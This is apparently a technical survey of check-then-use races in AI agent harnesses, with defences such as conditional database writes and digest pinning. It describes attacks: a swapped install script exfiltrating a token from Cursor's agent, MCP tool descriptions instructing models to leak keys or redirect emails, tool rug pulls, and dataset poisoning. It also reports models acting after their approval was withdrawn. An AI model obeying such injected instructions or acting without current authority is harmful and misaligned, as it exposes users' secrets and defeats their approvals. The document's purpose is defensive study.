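Both monitors may miss some changes, such as a layer that slides over a button through an animation, because ResizeObserver reports an element's size but not its position. Neither monitor can detect that a fare has risen on the airline's server while the page still shows the old one. Only the server can refuse that purchase, for example if the new fare exceeds a maximum price stated in the request.

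The failure rate also ignores unfinished tasks, so a harness that cancelled every action would get the best possible score, zero. On a page with a live price, this check would cancel nearly every action, because the price updates during almost every planning period. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless advertisement refreshes can cause unnecessary pauses and alerts. They suggest that websites keep advertisements away from controls, but an agent's operator can't rely on every site to do so. An operator can more easily limit the comparison to what the action depends on. For the ticket, that means the button, the fare, the flight and the address the page sends the order to.

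A faulty check for page changes can block valid actions on an unchanged page. In the forum thread *Browser_click always returns "Element reference is stale" in cursor-ide-browser*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports that its browser tool rejected every click because the page had supposedly changed. This happened even on a static page with a single button, although typing into the same elements worked. Developers should therefore test such a check on unchanged pages as well as changed ones.

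### Windows from other programs

A monitor inside a web page can't detect a window that another program opens on top of the browser. Xu studied this problem on an Ubuntu Linux desktop, assuming that the attacker already runs a program with the user's ordinary permissions. This is a strong assumption, because such a program could often do damage without the agent's help.

Xu's defence takes a new screenshot just before the click and makes three comparisons. The first covers a 160-by-160-pixel square around the click position. The second cancels the click if more than 0.2 percent of the pixels elsewhere have changed noticeably. The third checks for new windows with words such as "warning" or "security" in their titles. The three comparisons together take less than 0.1 seconds.

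| What appeared after the agent's screenshot | Clicks diverted without the defence | Clicks stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| A small banner or a dialog box | 0 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| A warning that filled the screen | 30 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| A hidden window, raised over the "Place Order" button | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| A transparent layer on the web page | 45 of 45 | 1 of 45 |

The defence stopped all 180 clicks in the first three rows. In the last row, it stopped only one, by coincidence, because of an unrelated animation in the browser. The screenshots before and after the change looked the same, but the transparent layer received the click and sent the order to the attacker's address. Xu proposes also comparing the page's internal structure to close this gap.

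The defence caused no false alarms in 30 runs without an attacker, but those runs took place on a quiet desktop. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, 0.2 percent is about 4,100 pixels, or a 64 by 64 square. A small video or a rotating advertisement could change that many pixels between any two screenshots and block one click after another. Ignoring moving areas would reduce the false alarms, but an attacker could then place the deceptive window in one of them.

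### A click that carries its own condition

In both defences, the harness checks first and clicks afterwards, so a short window always remains. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers close it with a new function. The harness would submit the click together with a precondition, such as the button's identity, its position or a digest of selected attributes. The browser would click only if the precondition still held, and otherwise return an error. This would make check and use atomic, like the safer way of opening a file in Unix. They also suggest letting the agent briefly freeze part of a page while it clicks.

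Chromium (2025), the open-source browser project behind Google Chrome, has implemented part of this idea in the code that carries out an agent's actions. The code checks that the live page still matches the agent's last observation. This check runs synchronously just before the action, to give the browser's state no further opportunity to change. If it fails, Chromium logs "TOCTOU Check Failed" and doesn't perform the action.

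Chromium also checks the target itself. For a click at a coordinate, it compares the element that would now receive the click with the one the agent observed there. For a click on an element, it tests whether something else covers the point where the click would land. This should detect the transparent layer that Xu's screenshots missed, because the layer would receive the click. However, the check doesn't compare text or prices, so a fare of 700 dollars would pass. An order button that looks the same but now sends the form to a different address would also pass.

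Chromium's code rejects a wrong or covered target only if a feature setting is on. Otherwise, it logs the mismatch and continues. It skips the comparison for a click at a coordinate if there is no earlier observation of the page. According to a comment in another part of Chromium, the check is impossible in that case, and what to do instead is an open question. For a payment, it is safer to take a new observation first.

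Microsoft Research has added similar checks to an interface that lets agents control the whole desktop. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two guards that run immediately before each action, even when the model sends a batch of up to 64 actions. When the agent acts on an element, one guard looks for that element in the data that programs provide for screen readers. It refuses the action if the element is missing, ambiguous or replaced, and never substitutes another element with a similar name. When the agent clicks at a coordinate, the other guard compares the current arrangement of windows with the one in the last screenshot.

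If the arrangement of windows doesn't match, the interface sends no input and returns a new screenshot. In one recorded run in a word processor, the guard rejected a batch this way. The model then chose new coordinates, and the interface carried out seven actions. The guard can't detect changes inside windows from their arrangement, though, so it would miss an advertisement that loads late in the browser. The researchers report higher benchmark scores for the interface as a whole, but those scores don't show how much the guards contribute.

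Agents can also add their own conditions. A batch may include a step that waits for an element to show certain text, and the batch stops if the text doesn't appear in time. For the paper supplier's invoice, the step before pressing "Pay" could require the total on the bank's page to read 480.00. If the bank has added its 25-pound fee and the page shows 505, the agent won't press the button. The harness should add this condition itself, using the approved amount, because the model might leave it out. It should check the full account number in the same way. The page could still change in the short time between this step and the click, and the condition can only test what the page shows.

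### What to do after a cancelled click

Cancelling a click is usually harmless when a payment can wait, but the agent still has to finish its task. It can take a new screenshot and ask the model again, but this creates another delay between screenshot and click, often as long as the first. If the page keeps changing, the model's second answer may be invalid too.

Chen and Wang compared this response with two others. One keeps the original action despite the change. The other uses a newer screenshot to update only the click position or the text to type, without calling the main model again. They ran 100 trials of each task with Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model.

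| What changed while the model was choosing | Kept the action | Asked the model again | Updated the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The balloon drifted at 2 pixels per second | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| The balloon drifted at 4 pixels per second | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| The balloon jumped once and then stayed still | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| A new login code replaced the old one | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| A banner pushed the button aside | 0% | Not reported | 100% |

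At 2 pixels per second, the original click still landed on the balloon, so reacting to the movement turned a success into a failure. Asking the model again added up to 6.1 seconds, in which the balloon drifted further, while an update took about a thousandth of a second. Asking again worked well when the page changed once and then stayed the same, as many web pages do after they finish loading.

Chen and Wang wrote each kind of update for a particular task, so the method doesn't yet work on arbitrary pages. It also can't correct a decision that is no longer right. In another task, a trading signal reversed while the model was thinking, so the model had to decide again.

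If the harness updates an action after a safety check, the updated action also has to stay within what the check allowed. If the "Pay" button moves, the harness can click its new position as long as it is the same button and does the same thing. If the login code expires, the harness can enter the current code, provided the approval was for logging in to that site. But if the total changes from 480 to 505 pounds, the payment needs a new approval.

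The harness should also limit the number of attempts, since some agents will always be too slow to enter a login code before it expires. After two or three cancelled or rejected attempts, it should stop and ask a person to complete the step.

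## Writing to shared records that others can change

Many of the records an agent writes to, such as a ledger or a calendar, belong to its own organization, and colleagues, programs and other agents edit them too. The agent usually reads a record with one tool call and changes it with a later one, so someone else's edit between the two calls can make the agent's change wrong. Rereading the record just before writing shortens this gap but doesn't close it. A database can close it by testing a condition and writing the change in one atomic step.

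### Gaps between tool calls

Lilienthal and Hong built their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, from an existing set of agent tasks in banking, Slack messaging, travel and office work. They kept 66 tasks that need at least two tool calls and examined the correct sequence of calls for each by hand. A task had a possible gap if one call read something and a later call relied on it being unchanged. They found such a gap in 56 of the 66. These are opportunities for attack, not successful attacks, and some changes, such as an edited calendar entry, may do little harm. Still, the pattern seems to be common in agent work.

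Rewriting the user's request to discourage plans with a gap barely helped, reducing their number from 55 to 53. The researchers also built a monitor using GPT-4o's labels of which pairs of tools were risky, based on the tools' descriptions. It found 25 percent of the gaps in the benchmark's reference sequences and 14 percent of those in the agent's own plans. Tool descriptions don't show whether a later call relies on an earlier one. For example, reading a calendar and then sending an email leaves a gap only if the email depends on the calendar.

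Tool fusing joins two calls into one tool, so the second call runs without waiting for the model. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average time between the calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. Accidental changes should fall within the shorter window about 24 times less often. Another program could still write to the record during those 0.07 seconds, even though the paper describes fused tools as atomic. Fusing is also suitable only when the model doesn't need to judge the first call's result before making the second.

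With all these measures, the share of runs with a gap fell from 12 to 8 percent. The 12 percent is hard to reconcile with the 55 of 66 plans (83 percent) that were vulnerable. Since 14 percent of 55 is about 8, which is 12 percent of 66, the figure may count only the gaps that the monitor found, which would mean that most gaps remained.

### Which changes should stop a write

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared several commit guards on sixteen operations. A commit guard tests a condition in the same step as the write. One operation promotes a snapshot, making a saved copy of a dataset the official one. The agent reads that the snapshot has passed validation and nobody has promoted it yet, that policy allows the promotion, and that the record is at version 17.

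While the agent is planning, another program might record a failed validation, which makes the promotion wrong and raises the version to 18. The program might instead update an audit field, which also raises the version to 18 but doesn't affect whether the promotion is safe. Or it might write a note to a separate monitoring table, which leaves the snapshot's record at version 17.

| Protection | Validation fails | Audit field changes | Note written elsewhere |
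|---|---|---|---|
| Preflight check | Misses a change after its read | Allows | Allows |
| Global counter | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Version number | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Predicate | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

A commit guard tests a condition in the same step as the write, unlike a preflight check, which rereads the record and then writes in a separate step. One kind of guard uses a global counter that goes up with every change in the system, and the write succeeds only if the counter hasn't changed since the agent's read. A version number works the same way for a single record. A predicate tests the safety condition itself, rather than whether anything changed. It requires that the snapshot has passed validation, its data are intact, policy allows the promotion, and nobody has promoted it yet.

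### The invoice ledger as a conditional write

For the 480-pound invoice, the firm's predicate has to cover the monthly limit, the approval and the possibility that a colleague has already paid. If the ledger and the invoices are in the same database, the harness can run this transaction just before it contacts the bank:

```sql
BEGIN;

UPDATE budget
SET    reserved = reserved + 480
WHERE  month = '2026-12'
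  AND  spent + reserved + 480 <= 500;

UPDATE invoices
SET    status = 'paying'
WHERE  id = 'PAPER-118'
  AND  status = 'unpaid'
  AND  amount = 480
  AND  approval = 'valid';

COMMIT;
```

Each statement has to change exactly one row. If either changes none, the harness undoes the whole transaction and doesn't contact the bank. Suppose a colleague's agent has already spent 100 pounds on printer repairs. The total would then be 580 pounds, so no row meets the first statement's condition. If both agents write at the same time, PostgreSQL, a widely used database, makes one wait for the other and then tests the condition again with the new total.

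The transaction reserves the money before it leaves the account. Once the bank confirms the payment, another transaction moves the 480 pounds from "reserved" to "spent" and marks the invoice as paid. If the bank refuses the payment, the harness releases the reservation. If the connection drops and nobody knows the outcome, the reservation has to stay until someone finds out, because releasing it could let another agent spend the same money.

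A version number would also prevent overspending. But if a colleague had bought stamps for 10 pounds, the version would have changed, and the guard would reject the invoice even though the total of 490 pounds is within the limit.

### Results with a change forced into the gap

Zheng and colleagues implemented the sixteen operations in PostgreSQL and used a second program to change the data between the check and the write. They ran 3,520 trials per method: 1,600 with a harmful change, 1,600 with a harmless one and 320 with none. A separate program then evaluated what the database had stored.

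| Method | Unsafe writes, all trials | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completions, all trials | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.22 ms |
| Preflight check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.30 ms |
| Global counter | 0% | 100% | 29.0% | 0.13 ms |
| Version number | 0% | 80% | 38.1% | 0.10 ms |
| Predicate | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.19 ms |
| Lock the row, then check and write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% | 0.52 ms |

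The 45.5 percent is simply the share of trials with a harmful change, so the preflight check stopped none of them. The 80 percent also follows from the design of the test, in which four fifths of the harmless changes touched the record itself. Neither number predicts what a firm will see in its own database. The ranking should carry over, though, because it follows from what each guard compares. (Safe completions include cases in which the other program had already done the job, which is why the predicate exceeds 54.5 percent.)

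Locking the row makes other programs wait until the agent's write is finished. This method had the most safe completions because harmful changes arrived too late to affect the write. A lock suits a check that takes a fraction of a millisecond, but holding one for four and a half hours while a bookkeeper decides would stop everyone else from using the budget.

A version guard blocks harmless work more often when the record changes more often. In *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance of refusing a valid action by applying the earlier formula for accidental changes to the time between reading the version and comparing it. If staff make six harmless edits to a ledger record per eight-hour day, the guard would refuse a valid payment 97 percent of the time over the four and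 a half hours between the automated check and the payment. If the harness repeats the check at 14:30 and uses the version from that moment, the chance falls to about 1 percent.

The version number has to come from the harness, not the model. Some designs ask the model to include the version it read in its tool call. If the model read version 17 but wrote 18, and a harmful change then raises the record to 18, the numbers match and the write goes ahead. When Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,456 proposals from three small open models, checking the version supplied by the model let through unsafe writes in 4.9 percent of decisions, while checking the version recorded by the harness let through none. One model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a wrong version in 43.7 percent of its proposals, and 14.7 percent of its decisions ended in an unsafe write.

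### Conditions that nobody wrote down

A predicate protects only against changes to the conditions it contains. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangerous changes that their predicates didn't cover, and all five got through every time.

| What changed after the agent's read | Predicate | Version number or global counter |
|---|---|---|
| The approval for granting a role expired | Allowed | Blocked |
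| Someone promoted a newer snapshot | Allowed | Blocked |
| Another replacement of the same password or key began | Allowed | Blocked |
| Another job began to use a file that the agent was about to delete | Allowed | Allowed |
| The quota for additional workers ran out | Allowed | Allowed |

Checking the version number caught the changes to the record, including ones nobody had thought of. That is a good reason to prefer this check for rare and dangerous operations on records that seldom change, where a few unnecessary refusals do little harm. It missed the last two changes because they were in other tables and affected neither the record's version nor the supposedly global counter.

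Adding the missing condition doesn't always fix the problem. The researchers extended the condition for deleting a file to require that no other job refer to it. This worked when the reference was already in the database. But when another program was still adding the reference as the deletion began, all 100 deletions went ahead, because the database checked the condition against its earlier contents. Making both programs lock the file's record before doing anything else stopped every unsafe deletion and added about 0.2 milliseconds. The invoice transaction doesn't have this weakness, because each of its statements tests only the row it changes.

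### Permissions and limits in another system

Many firms keep approvals or spending limits in a separate system, so the ledger's database can't check them as part of a write. Zheng and colleagues simulated this by checking permission first and then making an otherwise well-guarded write. When someone revoked the permission between the check and the write, the write still went through. This happened in 9.1 percent of all trials.

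*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduces unnecessary refusals while an action waits. The system records the facts behind a decision and the conditions those facts must meet. When a fact changes, it retests only the conditions that depend on that fact, which the paper calls selective revalidation. In the paper's example, an agent is waiting for approval to refund 80 pounds under a limit of 100.

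| What changes during the wait | Response |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name | Update the name and keep the refund |
| The limit falls to 90 pounds | Keep the refund |
| A corrected record shows that the product has no defect | Plan again |
| The limit falls to 50 pounds | Block |
| Another worker issues the refund | Block |

The system gave the intended response in all 210,000 runs, but these repeated only 15 cases whose conditions the developers had written. The runs therefore confirm that the software follows its rules, but they don't test whether developers will find the right ones. When the researchers randomly left out the link to the deciding fact in 1, 5 or 10 percent of unsafe cases, wrong approvals rose to almost exactly those rates. If it is unclear which facts matter, the safer choice is to link every fact the agent read and accept some extra rechecks.

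Selective revalidation is still a separate step before the write. Lyu and colleagues lowered a refund limit just after this recheck. All 100 refunds went through because the final write checked only the order's version, and the order hadn't changed. When the write also had to match the current version of the refund policy, the database rejected all 100. This check works only if the system that makes the change can read the policy's version in the same step.

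If a system checks the approval and the version separately, it can also accept an approval that was given for a different version. In an example from *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the manager approves the change for that version but then withdraws the second approval. Both checks still pass because the first approval is valid and the ticket is at version 8, even though no remaining approval covers that version. Each approval should therefore record the version that the approver saw.

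### Reservations and expiring permissions

Conflicts over a shared budget are harder to detect because the competing payments may have nothing else in common. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day. Two agents each transfer 1 credit from different accounts. As with the invoice and the printer repair, both checks pass and the team overspends. A database that checks only for conflicting changes to the accounts does not detect the overspending.

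In a larger test with 256 competing transfers, correct guards allowed 50, while checking first and transferring afterwards allowed about 80. Cedar, a program that evaluates written policies, did no better when it received the current total with each request, because it had no control over what happened after it answered. For the limit to hold, every payment has to draw on the same budget record in the step that commits the money, so a colleague who pays from the bank's app and enters the amount later bypasses the guard.

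Because the wait for the bookkeeper is long, the harness has to either reserve the 480 pounds at 10:01 or reserve nothing and test the budget again at 14:31. Reserving keeps the money available until the approval, but the printer repair at noon then has to wait, even if the bookkeeper later refuses the invoice. If the harness tests again instead, the repair goes ahead and the ledger rejects an invoice that the bookkeeper has just approved. Peng and Wu's system supports both options. Reserving makes sense for payments that must happen, such as rent, while testing again is fairer to everyone else when most requests are optional.

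*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* describes an approval system that grants permission as a single-use reservation for one exact action on one version of a record, with an expiry time. The system that holds the record uses up the reservation in the same step as the write. An unused reservation stays valid until it expires, even if the approver withdraws approval. If it lasts 30 seconds and both systems' clocks are within one second of the true time, the action can happen at most 32 seconds after the reservation is issued. A shorter lifetime reduces the risk that the action happens after approval is withdrawn, but makes it more likely that the reservation expires before a slow agent can use it.

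*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a program that holds the credentials for cloud systems and acts only on a signed certificate for an approved action. Each certificate contains the value of a central counter. By raising the counter, an operator can cancel all outstanding certificates at once, before they expire. This is useful in an emergency but unsuitable for withdrawing a single approval.

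The broker keeps a copy of the counter for up to five seconds. In tests, cancelled certificates stopped working after 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 seconds at most. If the broker can't reach the central counter, it refuses everything once its copy is five seconds old. Cancelling a certificate doesn't recall credentials the broker has already created for an action, and on Amazon's cloud these last at least 15 minutes. He and Yu limit this risk by restricting each credential to the approved action and resource. The broker added a median of 28 milliseconds to changes in Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, and 137 milliseconds to changes in Amazon firewall rules.

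Some systems offer neither a combined test nor a reservation. If the system carrying out an irreversible action can't test the permission or limit in the same step, Lyu and colleagues recommend refusing the action. After a refusal, the firm might ask the bookkeeper to make the payment. For an easily reversed action, such as changing a label on an invoice, a check just before the write is probably enough.

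### What agents do when authority changes

Telling an agent to act only while its approval is valid doesn't replace a guard. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* gave five models this instruction and then withdrew the approval or changed another condition during the task. The table counts runs in which the model completed the task without authority. Each model had 36 runs per condition, but Claude Fable 5's figures exclude runs that its provider blocked.

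| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

Without a signal, the models couldn't have discovered the change in 22 of the 36 runs, so the results in the first column were partly unavoidable. But even with a status tool, only GPT-5.6 Sol checked it consistently. Most of Qwen's failures after a notice occurred because it had sent the write together with the preparation step, before the notice could arrive. Success scores can hide the problem. On three customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, the official scorer gave full credit to all 13 changes that agents made after losing permission.

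A guard's message also affects what the agent does next. Zheng and colleagues told models that a guard had blocked their action when no retry was safe. When the message reported only that the record's version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy, the models tried again in 48.2 percent of cases. Including the current record instead lowered the rate to 26.6 percent. When the message explained that a safety condition had failed, the rate was 5.2 percent, and naming the condition and its current value lowered it to 1.6 percent. So the ledger should return "limit 500, already spent 100, payment 480" and not just "conflict", and the guard must still block any remaining attempts.

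### A conveyor that an operator has paused

Industrial machines raise the same problem, and mistakes there are more serious. D'Agati and colleagues describe a planning model that decides to restart a conveyor just as an operator pauses it to clear a jam. The machine's controller records the pause first, and other systems receive a copy of its state slightly later. In their main tests, which forced pauses at various moments, a check on that copy let commands start a paused line in about half of 1,100 trials.

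When the controller tested the line's state in the same cycle that carried out the command, no command started a paused line. But if the operator had paused and resumed the line in the meantime, this test allowed 28.5 percent of commands, because the line was running again. Checking a version number led the controller to reject all of them, because the number had increased with each change. The operator should decide whether such an interruption cancels a command. A predicate on a database record also misses the change if a bookkeeper withdraws an approval and then restores it.

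The version should cover only what the command depends on. When it also covered three fast sensor readings, between 37 and 100 percent of valid commands failed. A version that covered only the line state blocked no valid commands. A system can also raise the version only when a condition becomes true or false. Pressure changes below the limit then don't cancel the command, but a brief rise above the limit does.

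The researchers exempt stop commands from these checks, because an outdated record should never delay a stop. Each stop also cancels earlier commands still pending for the same machine. The experiments used software controllers without physical machinery, and emergency stops need their own safety system.

### Choosing a guard

1. List every fact that must be true when the write takes effect, who can change it, and which system holds it. For the invoice, the list includes the amount, the remaining budget, the approval and whether anyone has already paid.
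2. If all the facts are in the rows that the write changes and the list seems complete, use a predicate. If the list may be incomplete and harmless changes are rare, use a version number that the harness records. A global counter is rarely worth its false alarms.
3. If a fact is in another table, make everyone who changes it lock the same row first.
4. If a fact is in another system, have that system issue a single-use reservation with an expiry time, or move the fact into the same database.
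5. If a temporary change should also cancel the action, add a version number for that fact.
6. If none of this is possible, refuse actions that nobody can undo.

The approval digest described earlier is still necessary because it fixes which payment the harness may attempt. The guard checks whether the payment is still allowed when the harness attempts it.

### Forcing the change in a test

Ordinary load tests can make a weak check look safe. Zheng and colleagues ran their methods with up to sixteen programs changing records at random times. In the hardest setting, writing without any check was unsafe in 66 percent of attempts, while the preflight check was unsafe in at most 0.2 percent across all settings. The gap between the check and the write was so short that random changes rarely fell within it. When the researchers forced harmful changes into that gap, the check stopped none of them.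 The low rate may be realistic for accidents on a quiet server, but it is little guide to the risk from an attacker who can choose the moment, or on a busy server that pauses between the check and the write.

A forced-change test removes the element of luck. Developers add a point at which the test version of the harness stops after its last check. A second program then makes one change and saves it, and the harness continues. If check and write are a single database statement, the change goes in just before that statement. If the harness asks another system for permission, the change goes between the answer and the write. For the invoice, the developers could force these changes one at a time:

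| Forced change | Correct result |
|---|---|
| A colleague spends 100 pounds from the same budget | No payment |
| A colleague spends 10 pounds on stamps | Payment |
| Someone adds a note to the invoice | Payment |
| A colleague pays the same invoice | No payment |
| The bookkeeper withdraws the approval | No payment |
| The bookkeeper withdraws the approval and restores it | Whatever the firm decided beforehand |
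| The system that holds the approvals stops responding | No payment |

The harmless changes matter as much as the harmful ones, because a guard that refused every payment would pass all the other rows. Developers should check the stored records and what the test version of the bank received, because an agent may report success after a refusal. If the guard locks the record, the second program can't make its change in time. Zheng and colleagues let the second program wait 250 milliseconds, then made the change after the agent's write and recorded that it had missed the gap. Without a time limit, the two programs would wait for each other and the test would hang.

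Someone other than the guard's author should write the list of changes, ideally a person who handles the invoices every day. A developer who forgot a condition when writing the predicate will probably forget it in the test too.

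## Vetting tools, scripts and datasets that are fetched again later

A database can test a condition and write in one step because it holds the record. A pipeline often can't do the same with tools, install scripts, training images and model files, because they sit on someone else's server and the pipeline refers to them by a name or web address. If a reviewer vets what the address returns today and the pipeline downloads it again next month, the review covers only the earlier version. This is the same flaw as with Unix file names, but the gap between check and use can last for years. Rashidi notes that researchers study check-use races and attacks through tool servers separately, although both come from validating something that can change afterwards.

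| What someone vets | What the pipeline uses | Who can change it in between |
|---|---|---|
| An install script | A second download of the script | Whoever runs the web server |
| A tool's description and arguments | The definition that the tool server sends later | Whoever runs the tool server |
| The images behind a list of addresses | Whatever those addresses return at training time | Whoever owns the domains by then |
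| A model on a public hub | Whatever the hub now holds under that name | Whoever owns the account name by then |

### Reading one script and running another

Many programs come with a one-line install command that downloads a script and passes it straight to the shell. *Bypassing Cursor Agents Guardrails through a Script Inspection Design Flaw* (Lavi, 2026) describes a test at the security company Arnica in which Cursor's coding agent was given such a command. The agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, looked up the tool online, downloaded and read the script, and analyzed the program it would install. It judged the installation safe and ran the one-line command, which downloaded the script again.

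The test server returned a different script when the same client made a second request within five minutes. The second script read the secrets stored in the agent's environment and, as proof, sent out the first three characters of a GitHub access token. The agent normally hides such secrets when a user asks for them, but the scripts it runs can still read them.

Cursor ruled the report out of scope because a user has to tell the agent to install software from an untrusted host. That argument has some merit, since such a user is about to run the host's program anyway. But the agent had rejected less convincing versions of the same site, so a user might reasonably rely on its inspection. The address could also come from a project's documentation. Lavi gives no success rate. A weaker model, Composer 1.5, ran the command without reading the script.

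The harness can save the script, inspect the saved copy and run that copy with almost no extra effort. This still leaves a gap here, because the harmless script also downloaded a program. Running the saved script would download that program again, and the server could send a different one. The script compared the program's digest with an expected value, but it got that value from the attacker's server. Anyone who can replace a file can also replace a digest stored beside it. The harness should therefore record its own digests of everything the script needs, or download those files in advance and run the script without network access.

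### Tools that change after the user approves them

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server provides each tool's name, a text description and a schema listing the arguments it accepts. The model reads the description along with the conversation, so the description can act as an instruction. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated this with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read the user's private login key and pass it in an extra argument. Cursor's agent did so, and the confirmation dialog didn't show the key.

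The same notice warned of "rug pulls", in which a server presents a harmless description until the user approves the tool and then replaces it. The new description can affect the model even if the model never calls that tool. In another experiment, the adding tool's description included an instruction to redirect all emails, and the agent sent them to the attacker through a trusted email tool from a different server. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out that a server can influence the model before the model calls any of its tools, so an approval step for that server's calls comes too late to prevent this. In the invoice firm, a changed description in a calendar tool could instruct the model to pay a different account. The bookkeeper's approval card would show the account, but the bookkeeper would have to notice that it was the wrong one.

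The Model Context Protocol still leaves this gap open. According to its July 2026 specification, a server's tool list may change, and the server should notify subscribed clients (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) explains that the notice is meant to refresh the client's stored list, not to renew the user's approval. The changes listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) include caching hints but no signatures, digests or renewed approvals for tool definitions. A draft submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, proposes signing and pinning tool definitions, but it is not a standard.

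Most clients don't fill the gap either. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) surveyed eight products on 30 September 2026, using a test server that changed a file-reading tool mid-session. The new version dropped a sandbox restriction and accepted an outside web address, but kept the same name and description. The researchers could not determine how Claude Desktop and Cursor respond, and none of the other six products asked for a new approval. VS Code, for example, stores approvals under an identifier derived from the tool's name, so they survive the change. Vercel's AI toolkit can report changed tools, but only if developers turn this on. The scanner mcp-scan used to compare descriptions, which did not change here, and later dropped that comparison. The researchers ran only four of the eight products and relied on source code or documentation for the rest.

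Changes to servers are common, but most are probably not malicious. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so nobody can use it to check what a tool looked like when a user approved it. Among the 8,900 servers with several versions, 40.6 percent had changed something while keeping the same identifiers. This figure includes rewritten server descriptions, so it is a poor measure of danger. The 370 servers that moved to a different host under the same name deserve more attention. Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine migrations, but a client can't tell a migration from a takeover.

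A pattern search of the code of 14,353 servers found no openly malicious tool descriptions. It would have missed disguised instructions and any that a server adds later. Still, the result suggests that rug pulls, though easy to carry out, are rare so far in the public registry.

### Which tool changes need a new approval

A client can detect a changed tool definition by storing its digest at approval and comparing it with the digest of each new version. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* does this for descriptions and schemas and raises an alert when either changes. The drawback is the number of questions users have to answer. Ameur and colleagues compared several rules on 565 updates of 39 servers.

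| The client asks again when | Questions about existing tools | Main changes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Any part of the definition changes | 2,004 | New behavior behind the same definition |
| The schema changes | 1,197 | The same, and new descriptions |
| The schema may allow something new | 645 | The same, and new behavior released with a narrower schema |
| Some old calls may stop working | 617 | 412 schema changes that allow something new |

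The last rule tests compatibility, which is a poor measure of safety. In one update of Desktop Commander, a tool for running commands gained an argument called "shell" that lets the agent choose which program interprets the command. Every old call still worked, so the update would have passed a compatibility test. But a safety rule written for one shell may not cover how another shell would interpret the same text.

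The rule in the third row, which the researchers propose, requires a question about this change but not about changes that only restrict a tool. It requires about half as many questions as a rule that covers every schema change, though many of them may still be unnecessary. The 412 changes that compatibility checking missed all allowed an argument or field to take new values, but human reviewers confirmed an effect on the tool's target, the destination of its data or the way it ran in only 76 of them.

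The proposed rule also ignores descriptions, so it would allow the rug pull that Invariant Labs warned about. Changes to descriptions and titles alone account for 807 of the 2,004 questions. A client could avoid most of these interruptions by giving the model the approved description until someone has reviewed the new one. It could also combine the questions for each update. For example, one server added the same two arguments to 37 tools.

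A server can change what a tool does without changing the tool's definition, so comparing definitions won't reveal the change. If the tool runs on the firm's own machine, the firm can pin the whole package and its dependencies. A hosted tool runs elsewhere, so the firm has no code to compare. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a check that sends test requests to a tool and compares the answers with earlier ones. In a simulated rug pull, the check reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3 to 1.7 percent, but the agent completed only 9 of 16 tasks instead of 15. A server that recognizes the test requests could also answer those correctly and corrupt the rest. If a hosted tool can do serious harm, limiting what it can reach is safer.

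### Training images behind expired domains

Some large datasets for training image models contain web addresses and captions but not the images themselves, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Anyone who trains a model on such a dataset has to download the images, perhaps years after the publisher collected the list. An attacker can change the images in the meantime. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this attack split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the person training the model see different images at the same address.

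An attacker can take over a web address without breaking into the site, because domain names expire when their owners stop paying and anyone can then buy them. The researchers estimated that for 60 dollars a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have controlled 0.1 percent of it for 1,000 dollars, because collecting the list had taken almost a year and some domains had already expired.

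Altering these small shares can be enough to make a model mislabel a chosen picture. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M (0.00025 percent of the dataset) and trained a model on it. The model mislabeled the chosen picture as intended in 60 percent of cases. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack.

The remedy is to publish a digest of every image with its address, so that the download program can discard images that have changed. After the researchers contacted them, publishers added digests to six datasets, including LAION-400M. The researchers also added an option to check digests to img2dataset, the most popular download program. But three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no digests. Two older datasets of faces already had digests, but almost none of the programs for downloading those datasets checked them.

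Checking digests also discards many harmless images. Carlini and colleagues compared the original files of a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images with a new download in 2023.

| Result in 2023 | Images |
|---|---|
| Still online and identical | 1.1 million |
| Still online but changed | 1.8 million |
| No longer online | 0.4 million |

A strict digest check would have kept only a third of the original dataset. Most of the changed images had probably just been resized or recompressed, but these edits change the digest just as an attack would. Checking perceptual hashes, which stay the same after small visual changes, would keep more images, but an attacker can design a harmful image to match one. Downloading the files soon after publication and keeping them avoids most of the loss, if the organization has the storage and the legal right to do so.

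### Model names that become available again

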